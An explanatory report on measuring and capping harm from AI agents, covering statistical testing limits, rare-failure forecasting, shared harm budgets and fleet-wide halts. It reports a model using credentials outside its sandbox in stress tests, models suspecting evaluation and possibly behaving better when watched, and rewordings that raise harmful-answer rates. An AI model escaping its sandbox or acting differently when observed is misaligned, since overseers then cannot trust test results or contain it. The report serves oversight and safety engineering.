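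The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no limit on the probability of software errors, because the people who wrote it did not trust any method of estimating that probability. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not demonstrate it. Others argued that the standard was right not to ask for a failure rate of one in a billion, since nobody could demonstrate it. Data on how well the recommended practices worked would have helped both sides, but Littlewood and Strigini still found little of it in 2011.

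Development assurance is hard to apply to a language model. An engineer can trace a flight computer's requirements to the lines of code that carry them out, but a trained model has no such lines. British nuclear guidelines are a more useful precedent. They did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times it was called on. A plant that required greater reliability also needed a separate safety mechanism.

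Suppose an agent makes a dangerous payment once in 10,000 tries, and a separate check misses one dangerous payment in 10,000. If their failures are independent, a dangerous payment gets through once in 100 million tries. The operator can test each part with 30,000 trials without a failure, whereas testing the pair directly would take 300 million. Independence is more plausible if the check is a fixed limit in the bank's software than if it is another language model.

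### How the cost of a mistake affects the number of trials

The rule of three uses 95% confidence by convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* instead derives the standard of evidence from the decision to release a model. It compares two possibilities: an unsafe model with harm rate *p*, and an acceptable one with half that rate. Each clean trial makes the unsafe possibility slightly less likely. If releasing an unsafe model would be *L* times as costly as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe have fallen to 1 in L. Starting from even odds, this takes about

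n = 2 × ln(L) / p

clean trials, where ln is the natural logarithm. The paper's exact figures are:

| Cost of a wrong release, compared with a delay | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | Harm rate of 1 in 1,000 | Harm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed depends much less on how much worse a wrong release is than a delay than it does on the maximum harm rate allowed. If a wrong release were a million times as bad as a delay, the developer would need only three times as many trials as in the last row. Lowering the allowed harm rate tenfold always requires ten times as many trials.

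The number of trials needed also depends on the starting odds. A developer who starts out believing the model is nine times as likely to be acceptable as unsafe needs only about half as many trials for the 100-fold cost. A regulator that adopted this method should choose the starting odds itself, since every developer has a reason to be optimistic.

Public test sets are far too small to show that harmful answers are very rare. Even a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 174. A model that gave a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a perfect score. The paper assumes that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could run. That seems low for automated tests, but it may be too high where experts have to write the requests or judge the answers.

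Skilled testers can do better by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. Suppose that a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that it is unsafe fall ninefold. For a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same evidence would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. The 90% figure has to be measured by trying the same methods on a model known to be dangerous. Laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Even with that figure, the result shows how hard it is to make the model do harm, which is useful for a capability threshold, but not how often the model will do harm in ordinary use.

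Developers also publish too little for outsiders to apply these methods. In nine of their public documents, the paper found only one result that gave both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials. It came from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, so readers cannot tell how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported failure rate of 0% does not show that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials or explains its rounding; four failures in 1,000 trials, for example, would round to 0%.

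If testers check the results as they arrive and stop when the results look good, the usual statistical guarantees no longer hold. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that remains valid whenever they stop, which puts an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a kind of failure the tests have not yet found. The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. The certificates in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* put an upper limit on the chance that an agent completes a dangerous task in several steps, and they also depend on assumptions that the tests do not check.

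### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A clean result treats a query that almost produced a harmful answer the same as one that never would. Jones and colleagues use the difference to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. Developers can do this by collecting many answers to the same query, or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
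2. Keep the ten queries with the highest chances.
3. Convert each chance p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such dangerous queries are. The theory of extreme values gives reasons to expect the points to lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a chance.

Suppose that the most dangerous query in 100 has a 10^-8 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. The straight line means that the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a 10^-2 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 a 10^-1 chance, or 10%. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no harmful answers.

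Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the worse kind of error for safety, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous, was too low 72% of the time.

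The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A forecast based on only ten queries can change a great deal if one of them is unusual.

The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from a test of 100,000 queries to B's 73 billion actions a year would require almost six. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers change their methods and users find new uses for a model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast after release.

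### Making rare failures easier to count

Measuring the chance of a harmful answer to each query can take thousands of samples. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, although the same dangerous advice can be worded in many other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with fewer samples.

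The researchers first tested five small, freely available models on 313 harmful requests and found that checking one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes produce harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

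To estimate such chances with fewer samples, the researchers altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then corrected for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate of harmful answers is 1/2 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. This technique, called *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition, and could estimate chances of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

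The estimates that take less compute also showed how much a request's wording matters. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. With one rewording, the chance was 19%. Testing only the original wording would have understated the risk from that rewording by a factor of about 200,000. Estimates for many wordings are more useful, and those for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst results among the other 70% well.

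The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside regulator could not use it on most commercial models without the developer's help. The researchers tested it only on single answers from small models, while an agent may take hundreds of steps. A harmful answer also does not always cause harm, because someone may ignore the answer or a bank may block a payment an agent attempts.

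### Failure rates in stress tests and in real use

Developers often test agents in situations designed to make them misbehave. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, that deliberately included flaws the model could exploit. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

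It would be wrong to multiply 3.1% by a billion actions and predict 31 million break-outs. The figure is a rate per scenario, and each scenario offered a temptation that most real tasks do not. To estimate the rate in use, an operator also needs to know how often similar opportunities arise:

failure rate in use = frequency of the situation × failure rate in that situation

If one real task in 100,000 offered such an opportunity, the model would misuse it in about three tasks in 10 million. If one in 1,000 did, the rate would be 100 times higher. The operator cannot determine from the stress test which is closer to the truth.

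Ordinary test sets have a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The prompts may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble these queries, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

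A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in a British government test, an early version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

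A model might suspect that it is being tested in 90% of test scenarios and always behave well in those, but misbehave in 30% of the others. The measured failure rate would be 3%. In real use, where the model had less reason to be suspicious, the rate in the same situations could approach 30%, and running more test scenarios would only measure the 3% more precisely. A test could also overstate the failure rate, if a model took risks because it thought nothing real was at stake. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is therefore good evidence that behaviour in the test improved, but weaker evidence of how much it improved elsewhere.

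Failure rates from real use would avoid these problems, but few exist. Anthropic's study of tool calls did not count harms. The closest equivalent is Waymo's crash record. Waymo can calculate a crash rate because crashes are easy to notice and it knows how far its vehicles have driven.

### Which limits can an operator check?

Direct testing can verify failure rate limits down to about 1 in 10,000 if people have to judge the results, and about 1 in 1 million if a program can judge them reliably. For stricter limits, developers have to extrapolate from test results or combine safeguards that were tested separately. Since forecasts are often wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator that wants a rate below 1 in 10 million could require a forecast below 1 in 100 million.

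The strictest limits can only be checked in use, if at all. An agent exactly at its limit would be expected to cause three harms during the clean run that the rule of three requires. The length of that run therefore depends on how many harms the limit permits each year:

years of clean use needed = 3 / permitted harms per year

The table applies this to Deployment B and to Deployment A, the care company with 1,000 patients, under the combined rule proposed earlier:

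| Limit | Permitted harms a year | Clean use needed |
|---|---|---|
| B, all serious harms | 900 | about 1.2 days |
| B, deaths and permanent injuries | 9 | 4 months |
| A, all serious harms | 0.25 | 12 years |
| A, deaths and permanent injuries | 0.0025 | 1,200 years |

B's limit per action is stricter than A's, but B's operator could check it much sooner because B acts so often. A's operator would need evidence from other companies. If the operators of 100 deployments identical to A pooled their records, they could check the limit on serious harms in about six weeks, but checking the limit on deaths and permanent injuries would still take 12 years.

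Updates make this harder, because a new version may have new faults. If B's operator replaced the model every month, no version would run long enough to show that it met a limit below 36 harms a year. Older versions would provide evidence only to the extent that the new one behaved like them.

An operator can release a new agent in stages, just as it can stage an update, to test it on real requests before most people use it. After three million actions with no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be one in a million. At that rate, a next stage of three million actions would cause about three serious harms, and one of 30 million would cause about 30. This is another reason to review a deployment each time its volume doubles.

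Each stage has to last long enough for people to discover any harm. If patients usually discover a wrong prescription after a month, a first week with no reported errors is weak evidence of safety. Early users may also be more careful than later ones, and criminals may not attack a service until it is popular.

Early users bear a risk that nobody has yet measured. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that regulators could accept looser requirements at the start of a system's life, as long as they openly treated this as a decision about acceptable risk. The operator can reduce the danger by having the agent only make suggestions at first. If A's agents drafted prescription renewals while pharmacists still made every decision, the company could count the dangerous drafts without exposing patients to them. But it would learn little about mistakes that occur only when an agent acts on the results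 of its own earlier actions.

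## How can a limit on total harm be enforced while agents run?

Since testing can't prove that an agent meets the strictest limits, its operator also needs a way to cap total harm while the agent runs. Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed, because their computers can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. US regulators require brokers to check each order against a running total, and researchers have recently proposed similar checks for agents' actions.

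### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, 45 minutes of faulty trading cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, traces the loss to an incomplete software update. A technician had copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split large orders into small ones and relied on a counter to detect when a large order was complete. A change in 2005 had disabled that counter, so the code kept sending small orders.

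While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would probably not have stopped them. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but nothing halted trading when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If those positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

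Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those fail too. Knight had given its staff no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Checking each trade against a total

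Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such accidents, the Market Access Rule. The SEC had adopted it in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checks. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker's controls to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set limit "in the aggregate". The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size.

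The check has to come before the trade because people react too slowly. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, the program will have ordered $720 million of shares.

The rule limits the amount of money at stake, not the probability of an error. This is very useful because nobody has to know how often the software fails. If the check works, a broker with a $10 million limit can't build up a larger exposure, whether its program fails once a year or once a century. Frequency still affects the yearly total, because a fault that recurred daily could use up the limit every day. The loss can also be much smaller than the exposure. Knight, for example, lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions.

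SEC staff guidance, *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), leaves the size of a limit to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", though the broker must be able to justify its choice and keep it under review. Brokers have a strong reason to protect their own capital but less reason to protect other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices.

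Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Other firms have also struggled to apply limits to their business as a whole. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, criticises firms that rely too much on separate control systems without considering them together.

### The irreversibility budget

Agents can do harm in many more ways than a trading program, and some of their actions are much easier to undo than others. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes charging each action for the loss likely to remain after any refund, repair or cancellation. A draft order costs almost nothing because the company can cancel it, while a signed long-term contract costs a lot. All the agents draw on one account:

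1. When an agent proposes an action, a separate program that the agent cannot alter identifies the type of action and sets the charge.
2. The program adds the charge to everything the fleet has already spent or reserved. If the total would exceed the budget, it refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority to approve it.
3. Otherwise, it reserves the amount before the action goes ahead, so that two agents can't spend the same part of the budget.
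4. When the action is complete, the program records the charge as spent. If the agent cancels the action, the program returns the amount to the budget.

Knight's position limits lacked the third step, because they ignored orders that it had sent but that nobody had yet filled.

Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 agents that buy supplies for one company. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and a typical order is about $15,000. If a purchase goes wrong, the company recovers 75% of the price on average, and it will accept at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per trading day. In each run, news of a price rise briefly makes every agent 100 times as likely to buy. Buying early is sensible for each agent, but together they propose about 125 purchases during the burst, compared with about 24 in the rest of the day.

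The account charges 52% of each purchase's price, an amount that the unrecoverable loss should exceed only one time in 20. A $15,000 purchase therefore costs $7,800, and the budget covers 32 of them. The company would lose $3,750 on each on average, or $120,000 in total. The table compares this shared budget with separate checks on each agent's purchases, converting the results into dollars:

| Agents | Average loss with separate checks | Average loss with the shared budget |
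|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the limit | about $120,000 |
| 50 | $600,000 (2.4 times the limit) | about $120,000 |
| 200 | $2.4 million (9.7 times) | about $120,000 |
| 1,000 | $12 million (48 times) | about $120,000 |

With 50 agents, the separate checks approved every purchase, and the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. It never exceeded the limit with the shared budget, but Mohammadi calculates that 300 runs without a breach show only that the chance of one is below 1.3%.

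The comparison is a little unfair to separate checks, because each agent's limit stayed the same as the fleet grew. The company could have divided the $250,000 among the agents in advance, but each of 50 agents would then have had $5,000, less than the charge for one typical purchase. With a shared account, agents that need to buy can draw on what the others leave unused.

The shared budget allowed only 14% of the purchases proposed during the burst, and many of those it blocked may have been good decisions. Once the budget was used up, the agents also had to stop ordinary buying until the next period. When a separate authority could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, 93% of the purchases proposed after the burst went ahead. This added $75,000 of exposure, which the authority had knowingly accepted.

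In the simulation, doubling the budget caused the company to exceed its limit in a third of runs, even though the average loss under the original budget was only 48% of the limit.

### Why halting after a loss came too late

Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all buying once the observed loss reaches $250,000. When the company learned of each loss immediately, its total loss was only 3% over its limit. When it learned of each loss 50 time steps later, a delay as long as the whole burst, its total loss was 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as having no shared control.

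An instant circuit breaker set slightly below the limit might therefore have worked about as well as the budget while allowing more purchases. But a company rarely knows its final loss immediately, because it must first learn whether suppliers will accept cancellations or give refunds. For harms that take weeks to appear, such as those from a wrong prescription, a circuit breaker would be much too slow.

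### When the charges are wrong

The budget guarantees only that the charges stay within the limit. When the charges were half what they should have been, the real loss exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Charges that are too high are safer but can make the agents useless. When charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. An operator would notice that mistake, but charges that are too low cause no visible problem until losses occur.

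Charging accurately for each type of action is worth the effort. In a test with both refundable and final purchases, accurate charges let the agents spend 1.8 times as much as a simple cap on the total price did. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

Hidden correlation can make the guarantee fail even if every charge is accurate on an ordinary day. Suppose the price rise also makes suppliers refuse cancellations, so the company recovers 25% of the price instead of 75%. It would then lose $11,250 on each $15,000 purchase, or $360,000 on the 32 purchases that the budget allows. In the simulation, when recovery fell this much during the burst, the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs while the account still showed it within budget.

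The program could raise its charges when it detected a burst, but it had to do so almost at once. If it took five of the burst's 50 time steps, the company still exceeded its limit in 39% of runs, and if it took ten, detection did not help. An operator could avoid relying on detection by always charging for the worst burst it expected, but that would make the agents less useful on ordinary days.

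Such bursts are plausible because agents in the same situation tend to act alike. Mohammadi examined records of agents repeating tasks in a public test and found that the type of outside action they took, such as a refund or a deletion, depended much more on the task than on the individual agent. This finding does not show how often their losses would coincide.

### Setting money aside for each action

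The system that Chen tested in *Insuring Every Action* also sets money aside before an agent acts, but it compares each risky action with a safer alternative. Instead of paying a large refund, for example, the agent could draft one for a person to approve. The system charges the reserve a cautious estimate of how much more the risky action could cost than the alternative. If the reserve can't cover the charge, the system normally takes the alternative, so some of the work still gets done. An approval lapses if the relevant data change before the agent acts.

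Chen shows how to calculate reserves that are likely to cover the losses throughout a run. Suppose an operator wants at least a 95% chance that losses never exceed the reserves over 1,000 actions. The operator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the actions, so that each reserve has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being too small. The total chance of error is then at most 5%, even if errors tend to occur together, provided that each estimate takes account of everything that has happened so far.

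This guarantee is stronger than Mohammadi's but harder to achieve for large fleets. Over a billion actions, the chance that any given reserve is too small must be at most 1 in 20 billion, and no operator has enough data to check an estimate like that.

Chen's evidence comes from a database test, a controlled customer-service test and recorded runs of retail and airline agents. In a further trial, three models proposed changes to a live database, and none caused a loss when the reserve was small. The models differed in how many more costly actions they proposed after a refusal, so some would need larger reserves. The trials show that the system can block expensive actions, but they did not use insurers' records of real losses, so they do not show that its prices would be right in business.

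In Chen's system, payments below a fixed cap need no reserve, so an operator would still need a separate limit on the fleet's combined payments.

### Harms without a price

Chen does not put a number on the harm from commitments to outsiders, such as legal filings or emails to customers, because the operator cannot withdraw them on its own. The safe alternative is to refer each commitment to a person, which is reasonable for a legal filing but not for millions of emails a day.

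Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for harms that are hard to convert into money, such as lost data or an interrupted service. A regulator could likewise keep a budget for deaths and permanent injuries. Under the combined rule proposed earlier, Deployment B, the imaginary health assistant with 100 million users, would be allowed nine a year. If each prescription renewal had an estimated 1 in 10 million chance of causing one, the budget would allow 90 million renewals. But if the true chance were 3 in 10 million, those renewals would cause about 27 deaths or permanent injuries, while only nine would be counted against the budget.

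A limit on *potential* harm avoids this problem, just as a broker's limit does. A hospital could let its agents change at most 50 patients' doses before a pharmacist has checked the changes. If a faulty update made every change dangerous, at most 50 patients could receive a wrong dose, however likely the fault was. The hospital would have to accept some delay. It would still need to estimate the risk from rare, scattered errors, because those could hurt many patients over a year without ever affecting 50 at once.

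### Who would keep the account?

A single operator could keep its own account. Mohammadi's program took a few millionths of a second to reserve and confirm a charge, and one computer could process a few hundred thousand charges a second. Deployment B would need only about 2,300 a second. But the test kept the account in the computer's memory, and a real system would also have to store each charge permanently and coordinate several data centres. If two centres approve actions without coordinating, both can spend the same last $10,000. The operator would discover the overspending only afterwards, when it reconciled their records.

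If a total covers several operators, someone independent of them needs to track it. The Market Access Rule puts the broker in charge of checks because orders have to pass through the broker, and because a customer who ran the checks "would be policing itself", in the SEC's words. For agents, a bank could track payments and a pharmacy network could track prescriptions. The model's developer could track a whole fleet, but would know less about what each action meant. The rule partly solves that problem by letting a broker delegate some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the final customer better, while the first broker remains responsible for the result.

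However, each broker sees only the orders that pass through it. A customer with a $10 million limit at each of ten brokers could build up an exposure of $100 million. To prevent this with agents, a regulator or an industry body would have to track the total across companies, which would reveal a good deal about each company's business.

If the shared account broke down, every agent would have to stop or carry on without a limit. The keeper could reduce this risk by giving each operator a share of the total for an hour at a time, so that a short breakdown would not interrupt anyone's work.

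### Halting a fleet

When a budget fails, the operator may have to stop the agents altogether. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Another model monitors for problems and can have a job stopped, in which case the system rejects the job's next request for output. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news article, attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and reports that OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, it rejects all requests by default.

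Control Room covers OpenAI's research, and the company has separate ways to shut down its customer services. But during the same 35-second delay, Deployment B would take about 81,000 actions. If a faulty update made one action in 1,000 harmful, those actions would cause 81 harms. If nobody noticed the fault for an hour, it would cause another 8,300 harms before the halt began. The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system decides to intervene, so faster detection would usually prevent more harm than a faster halt.

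Knight's staff saw the problem almost immediately but took 45 minutes to stop it. At the average rate of loss, a halt within 35 seconds would have limited the damage to about $6 million. Even an instant halt can't reverse a payment that is already final, as Nagaraj and Lee's model implies.

A halt can also cause harm. An agent might cancel a patient's old prescription and then stop before issuing the new one. A false alarm could leave all of B's users without medical advice. An operator should therefore decide in advance what triggers a halt, who can order one, and how agents should deal with unfinished work. For a minor fault, the operator may only need to let agents finish their current tasks and give them no new ones.

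### Incident reports as a check on the estimates

Incident reports can show whether the charges in an account are realistic. If B's account is based on an estimate of 900 serious harms a year, the regulator should expect about 75 a month. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 150 in a month, so the regulator could then double the charge for each action until the operator found the cause.

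Reports are less useful for a small deployment. The care company in Deployment A has a limit of 0.25 serious harms a year, and even at exactly that limit it would have a 22% chance of causing at least one each year. One report would be a reason to investigate, but weak evidence that the company had underestimated its risk.

The comparison also depends on how many harms people report. If they reported only one in ten, 150 harms would produce 15 reports, which would look reassuring against an expected 75 harms. A regulator could estimate the share of harms that go unreported by checking a random sample of patients' records.

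Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for reporting AI incidents, and that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting them. They recommend making reports easier to file and collecting them from companies throughout the supply chain. A legal deadline for reporting does not help with an incident that nobody has noticed, and after the Hugging Face break-in, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

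Near misses and small losses are useful too, because they are more common than disasters. In October 2011 Knight lost almost $7.5 million when one of its systems kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Before the market opened on the day of the 2012 accident, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

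A shared budget for agents would also produce warnings. For instance, a sudden rise in refused actions could show that many agents were responding to the same fault. But the operator would have to make sure that someone read the warnings.
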